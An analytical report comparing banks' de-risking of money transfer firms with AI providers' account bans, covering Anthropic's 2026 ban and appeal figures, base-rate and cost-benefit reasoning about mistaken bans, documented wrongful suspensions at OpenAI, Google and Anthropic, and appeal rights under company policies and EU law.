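Some transfer firms moved money outside banks after losing their accounts. GAO interviewed 12 firms that sent money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia. All 12 said that they or their agents had lost accounts in the past ten years, and nine were using couriers or armoured trucks to move cash. Two of the four Somali firms had lost every corporate account.

Some firms had couriers carry cash to the United Arab Emirates, where a clearing house could send the funds on to Somalia. Others used couriers only within the United States, to bring cash from agents to a head office or a bank that would still accept it. Using couriers raised one Haitian firm's cost of moving money from about $15,000 a month to $90,000. Some firms used couriers even though they still had a usable bank account, because bank fees had risen so much that couriers were cheaper.

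The World Bank found similar workarounds among the 23 firms in its survey that had no bank access. Seventeen were still operating by sending money through other transfer firms, hiring cash management companies or using personal bank accounts. The other six could no longer operate regularly through banks.

If a money transfer firm uses a personal account, the bank may not know what the business does, which makes suspicious payments harder to spot. But a licensed firm that carries cash still has to register with FinCEN, keep records and report suspicious transfers, and anyone taking more than $10,000 in cash out of the country has to declare it.

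GAO worried that investigators would still lose track of the cash, because the declarations don't say whether it is a remittance and may name the Emirates as the destination when the money is going to Somalia. GAO asked the Treasury to assess this risk. In August 2018, the Treasury concluded that it could monitor these flows about as well as those through banks, partly because it lost sight of both once they reached foreign exchange houses. The Treasury was judging its own monitoring, but its conclusion weakens the claim that investigators must lose track of money when it moves to cash.

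There is less evidence that customers turned to unlicensed brokers. One informal system is hawala, in which a broker takes cash in one country and asks a partner in another to pay the recipient, and the two settle their debt later. A 2008 survey of Somalis in Britain found that 21% used informal methods, but this was before the closures began, so it shows only that they already had another option. Other research finds that people send less through official channels when fees rise. Some of the missing money may go through brokers, but some may never be sent.

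Merchants fits well with the claim that business moves to banks with weaker checks. Its chief executive was recruiting higher-risk clients in the years when other banks were dropping Somali firms, and regulators later found serious faults in its controls. But the regulators didn't say in their announcements whether those clients were transfer firms that other banks had rejected. The Center for Global Development said transfer firms might be moving to weaker banks, but offered only anecdotal evidence.

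### What happened to volumes and prices

Aid groups had feared that the closures would stop money from reaching Somali families. Hiiraan Online's *Money keeps moving toward Somalia, sometimes in suitcases* gives some evidence of harm. A community leader in Ohio said the price of a transfer from Cleveland had doubled as firms disappeared, and some companies were closing branches in cities such as Fargo and Kansas City.

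GAO found less disruption. Most of the 12 firms had left their fees unchanged or raised them only slightly, and some had accepted lower profits. Senders told GAO they were generally satisfied, although some had had delays or could not send large sums. Some Somali senders could no longer pay by cheque or online, and disliked having to carry cash to an agent.

Treasury officials saw no decline in remittances to any of the four countries, but this is weak evidence for Somalia, where firms had lost the most accounts. The officials relied on World Bank estimates, and the World Bank published none for Somalia. It also didn't collect prices for transfers from the United States to Somalia until the second quarter of 2015, after Merchants had left, so the report from Cleveland can't be checked against prices from before the closures.

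The Center for Global Development used the British financial regulator's register to count transfer firms before and after Barclays' decision. The number of firms didn't drop noticeably, and competition declined very slightly. The register doesn't show which firms lost accounts, so the count could miss firms that survived by becoming more expensive or less transparent.

The price of sending money home fell worldwide, including for countries with a high risk of money laundering, though it remained more than a percentage point higher for them than for others. Total remittances also kept growing, and Nance and colleagues found that they grew faster between 2016 and 2020 than in almost any other period since 1990. Prices might have fallen further if banks had kept serving small firms, but the evidence doesn't support the prediction of a general collapse. Much of the harm fell on the transfer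 firms and on customers who had to carry cash.

### What a bank must do before closing an account

US agencies first tried to reassure banks, telling them in 2005 that money transfer firms did not all carry the same risk. Several agencies repeated this in 2014 and 2015. Federal Reserve officials acknowledged to the Government Accountability Office that some firms seemed to have lost their accounts after the 2005 statement, contrary to its purpose. The Center for Global Development found that anti-money-laundering enforcement had not slowed substantially after the later statements, and suspected that banks were paying more attention to the fines than to the statements.

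Banks wanted firmer protection, and some suggested regulators promise not to punish a bank that had carried out a specified set of checks. Treasury officials objected that criminals might exploit such an exemption. They also refused to publish very detailed examples of compliance, because they didn't want banks to treat the rules as a checklist. They said they could not order a bank to open or keep an account.

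The Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* of April 2023 concluded that banks' decisions depended mainly on profitability, which was partly affected by compliance costs. It recommended more consistent supervision and that banks give transfer firms and charities longer notice before closing their accounts, but these recommendations were not binding on banks.

In February 2025, FATF revised its standard to emphasise that measures against money laundering should be proportionate to the risk. It also told countries to encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. The standard applies to governments, so it affects banks only through national rules and supervision. A small charity working in a safe country could benefit from simpler checks, but a Somali transfer firm probably would not, since most banks would still rate it as high risk.

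President Trump's executive order on fair banking, signed in August 2025, deals mainly with banks that refuse customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank dislikes for political reasons. It calls for decisions based on an individual, objective assessment of risk, and it gave federal regulators until early February 2026 to remove reputational risk from their guidance. This takes away one reason banks gave for avoiding transfer firms, but it does little for a firm whose fees don't cover the bank's cost of checking it.

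In Britain, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require banks to give payment firms access to accounts on an objective, proportionate and non-discriminatory basis. A bank that refuses or withdraws access must give its reasons to the Financial Conduct Authority. A newer rule, which also covers ordinary customers, applies to contracts made from 28 April 2026. A bank must usually give 90 days' notice before ending such a contract, up from two months, with a specific explanation and information on how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Exceptions include suspected serious crime, and a bank doesn't have to give an explanation if doing so would break the law. Because the rule doesn't cover older contracts, there has been little time to see its effects.

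If these rules had applied to Dahabshiil in 2013, Barclays would have had to justify dropping a firm because of its size, wait until at least 6 August instead of 10 July to close the account, and give the company its specific reasons. Barclays could still have closed the account, and the extra four weeks would have been little help to a firm that no other bank would accept.

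## Anthropic's account bans and how many may be mistaken

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day. Outsiders know the details of only the few cases that users have made public, whereas a court could examine one firm's case in detail after Barclays dropped its money transfer clients in 2013. Any estimate of the number of mistaken bans therefore has to start from Anthropic's totals.

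### Bans and appeals since 2024

Anthropic reports how many accounts it banned in each half-year, how many appeals it received, and how many bans it reversed on appeal. The percentages below are based on its rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned per appeal | Overturned per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
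| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In early 2026, Anthropic's account bans and the appeals against them both rose about eightfold from the previous half-year, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Banned users appealed at about the same rate as before (3.5 appeals per 100 bans, compared with 3.6 in late 2025), but their appeals succeeded three times as often.

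The totals could mean that Anthropic was banning more of the wrong people, that its reviewers had become more lenient, or that the new bans included more mistakes that are easy to correct. For example, a user whom a location check placed in the wrong country can send a document as proof, while a user flagged for an ambiguous conversation has less evidence to offer.

### Possible reasons for the rise in 2026

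Anthropic gave no reason for the rise when it published the figures in July 2026, and it didn't break the bans down by offence.

Anthropic's growth could account for much of the rise in bans. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, so it grew 14-fold in a year, while bans grew nearly 17-fold. Bans per million dollars of revenue therefore rose only from about 590 to 700. But revenue is a rough guide to the number of accounts, because it also rises when existing customers spend more. The size of the business also doesn't easily explain why bans fell by 37% between late 2024 and early 2025.

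Anthropic's stated grounds for banning accounts have also widened. The text accompanying its figures for late 2024 and early 2025 mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic was also listing breaches of its consumer terms, its commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. If the company began counting new kinds of bans then, the early totals aren't comparable with the later ones. But the change can't explain the jump by itself, because the longer list already applied to the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned only 1.45 million accounts.

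Identity checks may have exposed some fake accounts. Anthropic was introducing them in April 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. They probably explain a small part of the increase at most, because they applied to "a few use cases" and were new in the last few months of the period.

Child abuse material accounts for an even smaller share of the bans. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. If every report had led to a separate ban, those bans would have made up 0.13% of the total.

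In *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), Chinese technology journalists offered two guesses about why so many accounts were banned: bulk registration for the black market, and checks on whether users were in a supported region. Bulk registration is plausible because it can produce huge numbers of accounts at little cost. The article also mentions users who lost their accounts within 15 minutes of signing up, before they had sent a message. Anthropic can't have based such bans on conversations with Claude, so it would have had to use something like the user's location, payment details or device.

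Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which summarises the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. The expansion came too late to affect the 11.4 million, but it could raise the total for the second half of the year.

### Why the appeal figures don't give an error rate

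The false positive rate of a detection system is the share of honest users it flags. For bans, that is the number of honest users Anthropic banned divided by the number of honest users it has. Anthropic publishes neither number. In the European Union, where it has to report on the size of its audience, Anthropic says only that it averaged "well below" 45 million monthly users in the six months to October 2025.

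The appeal figures also don't measure the share of bans that are mistaken, which people who lose an account may care about more. Overturned appeals came to 0.37% of bans in early 2026, but this excludes honest users who never appealed and those whose appeals reviewers wrongly rejected. Some users may not bother to appeal when they can easily switch to a rival service.

Applying the 10.6% success rate to all 11.4 million bans would give 1.2 million mistakes. That could easily be far too high, because people who appeal aren't a random sample. Someone who has lost months of work has far more reason to appeal than the owner of a throwaway account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to longform.social's *Anthropic alleges large-scale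 distillation campaigns targeting Claude* (2026), Anthropic said the aim was to train their own models on Claude's answers. That is an average of 8,000 accounts per company, and anyone running that many fake accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban. These campaigns could explain only about 0.2% of the bans in early 2026, but smaller operators may work the same way.

The invented scenarios below show how little the published totals reveal. Both match Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026.

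| Invented figures | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users banned | 60,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share of them who appeal | 80% | 7% |
| Appeals from honest users | 48,000 | 140,000 |
| Share of those appeals that succeed | 87.5% | 30% |
| Overturned appeals | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Appeals from misusers, all rejected | 350,000 | 258,000 |
| Total appeals | 398,000 | 398,000 |
| Share of all bans that are mistaken | 0.5% | 17.5% |

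If few bans are mistaken, most honest users who are banned appeal, and reviewers correct 70% of the mistakes. If many are mistaken, most of these users don't appeal, and reviewers reject most of those who do. More than 30 times as many honest people lose their accounts in the second case.

凤凰网 concluded from the low success rate that appeals are nearly useless, and assumed that most people who appealed were serious users of Claude. If they were, Anthropic is rejecting many honest people. But a 90% rejection rate could also result from reviewers judging correctly, if misusers file most of the appeals. Some people appeal repeatedly, which lowers the success rate per appeal without changing anyone else's chances.

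Other companies' rates of successful appeals aren't enough to show how many of Anthropic's bans are mistaken. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows that Tumblr, a blogging site, approved 42% of appeals from EU users in the second half of 2025, four times Anthropic's rate. Many of those appeals may have concerned a single post, which a reviewer can reread in a minute. The 42% also includes decisions that Tumblr changed but didn't fully reverse.

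It also isn't always clear what counts as a mistaken ban. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company end a user's access if it suspects a violation, so a ban can follow the rules even if the suspicion later proves wrong. Someone who uses Claude to write poetry in an unsupported country breaks a rule but harms nobody. A reviewer would be right to uphold a ban in that case, but it would be misleading to count it as misuse that Anthropic had stopped.

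### What data would settle the question

The most useful step would be for Anthropic to have independent reviewers examine a random sample of its bans without knowing the original decision. The sample wouldn't have to be large. If reviewers checked 2,000 bans and found 5% mistaken, the true share would probably lie between 4% and 6%, which would be precise enough to tell the two scenarios apart.

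It would also help if Anthropic published bans and overturned appeals by reason, and separately for paid accounts, free accounts and accounts that had never sent a message. If 11 million of the bans fell on empty accounts created by software, all the mistakes would be among the remaining 400,000, and the error rate for real users would be much higher than the overall rate of 0.5%. In the scenario with 60,000 mistakes, it would be 15%.

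Independent review would require showing outsiders private conversations, including those of people who had done nothing wrong. Social media has a similar problem. The Appeals Centre settles disputes between users and online platforms in the EU, including disputes over account suspensions. In the "vast majority" of suspension cases, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms can't or won't provide the content the Centre needs to reach its own view. A provider could limit the intrusion by removing names or by having auditors work on its premises, though reviewers would sometimes need identifying details to tell research from an attack.

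### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* site lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic made. It doesn't give a worldwide total for bans or appeals.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more detail about moderation in Europe. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that companies must state how many complaints they received, whether they upheld or reversed the original decisions, and how they use automated tools. But it is hard to work out from these figures how many people lost access. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company classed warnings as suspensions, so someone who received a warning and kept using ChatGPT could be counted as suspended. The company also counted several actions separately when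 they concerned the same piece of content.

OpenAI's EU report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible error, but it gives no error rate for closed accounts. OpenAI says that trained staff typically confirm the individual violations that can lead to closure, and that experts regularly check the staff's work. An automated system tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. Staff also review appeals. These safeguards are reasonable, but describing them doesn't show how often accounts are closed by mistake.

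Appeals may undercount mistakes at OpenAI too. Under its *Transparency and content moderation* policy, the company may take action against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by sending clearly unfounded notices. This rule could spare reviewers some pointless work, but it might also discourage honest users from appealing when they aren't sure what they did wrong.

Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, the services on which EU law imposes the strictest duties, but not Gemini, its AI model. Anthropic therefore publishes more about its bans than its two main rivals do, and attracts more criticism for the numbers as a result. Its 11.4 million bans don't show that it is stricter or more careless than those rivals.

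### Why an accurate system can flag mostly honest people

Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when misuse is rare. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and 0.1% of them belong to misusers. Its detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest users.

The detector flags 90,000 of the 100,000 misusers and 99,900 of the 99.9 million honest users. Although it clears 999 of every 1,000 honest users, only 47% of its 189,900 flags are correct, because honest users outnumber misusers by 999 to one.

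How often the flags are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that belong to misusers. Here is the same detector at four different base rates:

| Misusers as a share of accounts | Misusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
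| 5% | 4,500,000 | 95,000 | 98% |

The number of real misusers flagged changes from row to row, while the number of honest people flagged stays nearly the same. A provider could therefore be right about nearly all its spam bans and wrong about most of its bans for planning an attack, even if its detectors for both were equally accurate.

Some evidence suggests that rule-breaking in general is much more common than 0.1%. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The share of accounts may differ from the share of revenue, since one large business can spend more than thousands of individuals. Anthropic also decided who had broken the rules, so the estimate includes any honest customers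 it misjudged. Still, if several percent of its accounts break some rule, most of its bans could be correct even with an imperfect detector.

The provider can also make fewer mistakes by checking each flag before it acts. In the original example, suppose human reviewers clear 95% of the flagged honest users and 5% of the flagged misusers. The provider bans 85,500 misusers and 4,995 honest users, so 94% of its bans are correct. This works only if the reviewers and the detector tend to make different mistakes. A reviewer who sees one alarming message without the rest of the conversation may well repeat the detector's error.

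Human review is expensive at Anthropic's scale. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 11.4 million bans, review would take 950,000 hours, or roughly 1,000 people working full-time for six months. Anthropic's overview for EU regulators doesn't include the number of bans that a person checks. It would make sense to skip review for accounts that software has obviously created and spend the time on accounts with a long history of ordinary use.

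### When a ban does more good than harm

A ban can be worthwhile even if there is a good chance that the user is honest. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is a misuser and *H* the harm that a misuser would do with the account. Let *e* be the share of that harm which the ban prevents, and *C* the cost of a ban to an honest user. On average, banning the user prevents harm worth *p* × *e* × *H* and costs honest users (1 − *p*) × *C*. The ban does more good than harm when

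*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The detector in the first example gives *p* = 0.47. Suppose a misuser would do $2,000 of harm and a mistaken ban costs an honest user $500. The expected cost of banning is then 0.53 × $500, or $265, and the expected benefit is 0.47 × $2,000 × *e*, or $940 × *e*. The benefit exceeds the cost if *e* is above about 0.28, meaning the ban prevents more than about 28% of the harm. It probably won't prevent that much if most banned fraudsters resume their fraud within an hour.

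Changing only the harm gives very different answers:

| Invented case | Harm per misuser (*H*) | Share of harm the ban must prevent (*e*) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spam | $100 | More than 100%, so a ban never pays |
| Small-scale fraud | $2,000 | 28% |
| Help with a biological weapon | $1 million | 0.06% |

The $1 million for biological weapons is an average that includes many people who would fail. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and access to the model raises a misuser's chance of carrying one out by 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $1 million.

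Under this rule, a provider can ban up to *e* × *H* / *C* honest people for each misuser before the bans do more harm than they prevent. For biological weapons, that limit is 200 honest people per misuser, even if a ban prevents only 10% of the harm. A detector could therefore be worth acting on even if more than 99% of the people it flags are honest.

That conclusion assumes that a ban costs an honest biologist $500. If a ban delays a vaccine project and costs $50,000, the acceptable number falls from 200 to two. *H* is even less certain, because nobody has a good estimate of how much a given model raises the chance of an attack, and a tenfold error in that estimate changes the answer tenfold. A provider that fears a catastrophe can justify almost any ban by choosing a large enough value for *H*.

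Published cases of misuse don't provide a typical value for *H* either. In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. It says these are the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The average banned account probably did much less harm, and banning one of thousands of accounts belonging to the same operator may have prevented almost none.

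The rule also compares a ban only with doing nothing. In the fraud example, if *e* is 0.5, an immediate ban is worth $205 on average, because it prevents $470 of harm and costs honest users $265. A review that reliably identified the honest users would save that $265, so it would be worth doing if it cost less than that and the misuser couldn't do much damage in the meantime. A rate limit or an identity check might also do better than a ban. Review would be a waste of money for a throwaway account, though.

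The calculation leaves out some of the people a ban affects. Bans may deter other would-be misusers, but they may also make honest users afraid to ask about medicine, crime or computer security. If a business loses its account, its customers lose service too, so *C* can be thousands of times higher than for an individual. Adding up everyone's gains and losses also does not settle whether it is fair to make one honest person bear a loss for the safety of others without an explanation or a way to be heard.

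Banks gave up very little income when they dropped money transfer firms, but Anthropic would lose more by banning customers who break its rules. If the 5% to 7% estimate held for the first half of 2026, those customers brought in $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in those six months. That gives Anthropic a financial reason to leave some accounts open, particularly the largest ones.

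## Mistaken suspensions and the right to appeal

Several incidents from 2026 show how a mistaken ban affects the banned user, information that Anthropic's totals don't include. Companies confirmed only some of the details, and the rest come from users.

### OpenAI's faulty suspensions in June

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended an unknown number of accounts by mistake. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the company's status updates, begins at 13:26 UTC with a report of trouble logging in and using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. About two hours later, OpenAI wrote that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended".

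OpenAI announced at 16:09 that all services had recovered and at 19:09 that it had restored access. At 21:19, its staff were still finding more affected users and repairing their subscriptions and credits. They closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, nearly 17 hours after it began. OpenAI emailed the people affected, but its public updates did not include the cause or the number of accounts.

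Some users may have stayed locked out for longer. The following week, in *Account Deactivated* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user called rvarella complained that the company was still denying appeals without explanation. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. They didn't confirm that the issue had affected anyone whose appeal was rejected.

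OpenAI could look for these accounts in its own records because the same fault had affected them all, but it can't do that when a detection system wrongly flags a single person. Counts of successful appeals may leave out accounts that a company restores on its own initiative, which is another reason to treat such counts as incomplete.

### The November complaints about ChatGPT

The complaints that began on 7 November are harder to judge. When VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) appeared the next day, OpenAI hadn't explained the closures or said how many there were.

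One subscriber to OpenAI's $200-a-month Pro plan reported losing an account without an email or a warning. The user belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists and protected the login with a physical security key. The user suspected a VPN was the cause, because it had made the connection appear to come from several countries, but nothing confirmed this. Another Pro user said OpenAI had closed their account over a link to a previously banned one. The user denied having any other account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later.

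A third person, who had paid for ChatGPT for about four years, said a first appeal failed within minutes and a second, more detailed one failed in about a minute. OpenAI has told EU regulators that its staff review appeals, which seems inconsistent with a one-minute rejection, though software may have closed the second appeal because the first had already failed. The speed is weak evidence of whether the original ban was right, and people who broke the rules also have a motive to complain.

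VPNLab.io describes a similar wave of complaints in late June. One of the users later reported that OpenAI had restored their account and apologised, but moved it to the free plan.

### Google disables a whole account

On 28 November, a developer known as Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. According to the notice, described in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), someone appeared to have used the account alongside several others to break Google's policies, and a bot might have created it. If Noah didn't resolve the matter, Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027.

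Noah said that Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, asked him to prove his identity before he could use its models, and that he lost a secondary account while trying to do so. Google restored it within a day. He later explained that activating a trial after leaving the account inactive for a long time had set off Google's fraud detection.

Google admitted the error on 30 November. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), the company called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had "nothing to do with AI usage". It blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and compared them to a bank's monitoring for fraudulent access.

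By then, many developers were afraid that they could lose their email by using Gemini. Google replied that when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them and then disables only that service. On 1 December it wrote part of this policy into Antigravity's terms. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the new terms limit the penalty for breaking them to losing access to Antigravity.

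This wouldn't have helped Noah, because Google hadn't disabled his account for misusing AI. The Gemini API also has a separate abuse policy, and closures under it could extend to other Google services. Google's other remedy, letting more people recover their accounts by text message, fits his case better. Millions of people also saw Noah's post, and someone at Google DeepMind publicly promised to help him, but Sharma points out that most users have only the appeal form.

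### Companies that lost Claude

Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts on Friday 17 April. Pato Molina, one of its executives, said Anthropic accused the company by email of breaking its usage policy but didn't say which rule it had broken, and that the only way to appeal was a Google Form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that staff lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours.

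Tom's Hardware reported that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. It couldn't tell whether Anthropic had corrected the mistake through its ordinary process or because of the publicity. It is also not known whether one employee's messages triggered the ban. Molina had little chance of finding out from the email, which didn't describe the violation.

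The evidence for a second case is weaker. A second-hand account on besthub.dev describes an American farm technology company whose 110 employees all lost access to Claude on a Monday morning. Each received the same email, which didn't mention that the ban covered the whole company, and an appeal went unanswered for 36 hours. The company's API keys kept working and incurring charges, and a renewal invoice arrived the next day. If this is accurate, Anthropic shut out the employees but kept serving the company's software, which would make little sense if it thought the company was dangerous.

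### Why dependence makes a mistake more expensive

A mistaken ban tends to harm long-standing customers the most, because stored work builds up over time. Someone who has kept notes in the same account for four years will find it harder to switch to a rival, since the notes stay in the old account. Long-standing customers are also less likely than new ones to be running throwaway accounts.

The loss from a mistaken suspension is even greater when a business uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose an agent checks a wholesaler's invoices overnight and passes the correct ones on for payment. If its model stops responding at midnight, the wholesaler may not notice until suppliers complain. Moving the agent to another model means changing its instructions, reconnecting it to the company's systems and testing it again, since a different model may make different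 mistakes.

A suspension can do damage beyond AI, since many people also use a Google account to log in to other companies' sites. In a complaint that circulated alongside Noah's, the developer Ed Andersen said Google froze his payments account after he tried and failed to buy fried chicken with his phone, which stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Andersen's problem began with a payment, not with AI, and he didn't say he had lost his whole account, but his case shows how one automated decision can affect several connected services.

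A British developer named Balakhonov wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Account Deactivated in Error*, that losing his account had harmed his users as well as his business. He said he spent $100 to $300 a month on the API, so OpenAI's lost income would be a poor measure of the total damage.

Banning a whole company greatly changes the earlier fraud calculation. Suppose a mistaken ban makes each of 60 employees lose four hours of work, worth $40 an hour. The company loses $9,600, compared with the $500 assumed for an individual. If there is still a 47% chance that the account belongs to a misuser, the expected cost to honest users is 0.53 × $9,600, or about $5,100. Preventing a $2,000 fraud would save only $940 on average, so the ban would do more harm than good. The fraud would have to be worth about $10,800 to justify the ban. A company with 60 accounts might well be able to do that much harm,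 but the provider should have some reason to think so before it cuts everyone off.

Businesses can rarely expect the provider to pay for such losses. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to individual plans in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. If a customer uses one of these plans for business, the terms exclude liability for lost profits and lost data as far as the law allows. They limit any other claim to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For a Pro subscriber who paid $200 a month for the full 12 months, the limit would be $2,400.

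### How users can appeal

An appeal can shorten a user's lockout, an export can save their stored work, and a refund can repay them for a service they no longer have. The three companies offer different combinations of these.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to appeal | A form, after logging in to the banned account | A link in the closure email, or a separate form | An appeal form, with recovery by text message in some cases |
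| Reasons | Lists general grounds for bans, but doesn't promise to name the one that applied | Says the closure notice contains the reason | Promises a warning before disabling an AI service |
| Human review | Says its safeguards team "can further investigate" | Says staff review appeals | No promise in its November statement |
| Data export | Available to banned consumers, with some restrictions | In Europe, tries to give notice so that users can export first, with exceptions | No promise in its November statement |
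| Refunds | Not mentioned in its guidance on appeals | Takes questions by email during a temporary suspension | No promise in its November statement |

Anthropic offers the clearest right to data. Under its current guidance, it also gives people whose organisation it has put on hold a button to request a review. That improves on the form Belo described if the reviews are quick, but Anthropic warns in the same guidance that replies are taking longer than normal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a deadline for deciding appeals in its guidance, so a business can't tell whether to wait or start rebuilding on another model.

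OpenAI's documents differ on what users can expect when it closes their accounts. Its help page on closures refers users to the notice for the reason, but its *Transparency & content moderation* policy doesn't guarantee a notice and says only that the company "may reassess" a decision on appeal. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan, a country OpenAI supports, says the company closed their account on 30 March without naming a violation, rejected the appeal within a day and refused to consider another. The account still held prepaid credits, and a billing specialist was considering a separate refund request.

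For consumers in Europe, OpenAI's terms require it to act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account. It must make reasonable efforts to give users notice so that they can export their data, unless notice would be inappropriate, risky or illegal. These exceptions are sensible when a user is planning an attack, but OpenAI judges when they apply. The terms also let customers cancel within 14 days of a purchase and get back the unused part of the fee, but they don't specifically promise a refund to users OpenAI has banned.

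### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users firmer rights, but only for some services. If a company that hosts users' content suspends an account because of that content, it must give a specific reason, including the facts and the rule it relied on and whether it used software to reach the decision.

Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, have further duties. They must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and they can't let software alone decide complaints. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified outside body such as the Appeals Centre. The company must engage in good faith but doesn't have to accept the outcome.

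These rules suit social media better than chatbots, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. Anthropic says the EU's reporting templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. Its report under the Act, for May to December 2025, deals only with moderation of the parts of Claude.ai that the law covers, and the overview doesn't specify which parts those are. A European whom Anthropic bans over a private conversation therefore can't be sure of having the Act's full rights.

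OpenAI's report for 2025 covers more of its business: ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the complaints process that the Act requires. The report doesn't list the API, which is covered by a separate business contract. That contract may matter more than the Act to a company whose product runs on an OpenAI model.

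On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. Anthropic's reported EU audience is too small to qualify.

ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act doesn't in itself give banned users a new right of appeal. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including risks to fundamental rights, by January 2027. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission hasn't designated the chat function in its own right, but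 argue that OpenAI may still have to assess it as a system related to search.

The designation brings independent audits and access to data for approved researchers. Researchers might obtain the error rates that OpenAI doesn't publish if they could persuade regulators that wrongful bans threaten users' rights on a large enough scale. That is uncertain, because they would also have to connect the bans to the service the Commission designated.

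### Whether to give reasons

A provider has a good argument for keeping its suspension notices short. If it tells the operator of 500 fake accounts that it closed one because the payment card matched 40 others, the operator will buy more cards. Even a vaguer reason can help the operator, who can change one detail at a time and see which accounts survive. US Treasury officials had a similar worry about giving banks a fixed list of checks.

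But a provider can name the rule without revealing how it detected the violation. If Anthropic had told Belo that it suspected fraud, and which employee's account had raised the suspicion, Molina could have investigated. A fraudster would have learned little, since they would already have known about the fraud. The Act makes a similar distinction by not requiring companies to give a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

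Some reasons are hard to give even to an honest user. The Pro subscriber who lost an account over a supposed link to a banned one would need to know which account OpenAI meant, but telling them could expose a stranger's private information. A specific reason can also be wrong, as Noah's was, but it is still more useful than none because it gives the user something to disprove.

Cost is a weaker objection to reviewing every appeal than to reviewing every ban. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If a person spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 99,500 hours, about a tenth of the earlier estimate for reviewing every ban. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $5 million, or 0.03% of the company's revenue in the same period.

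The number of appeals might not stay that low. An AI model can write a plausible appeal in seconds, so operators of fake accounts could flood the queue if a person had to review every appeal. A provider could limit this by guaranteeing human review only to accounts with a long payment history, but honest people on free plans would then have only the automated process.

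## The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account

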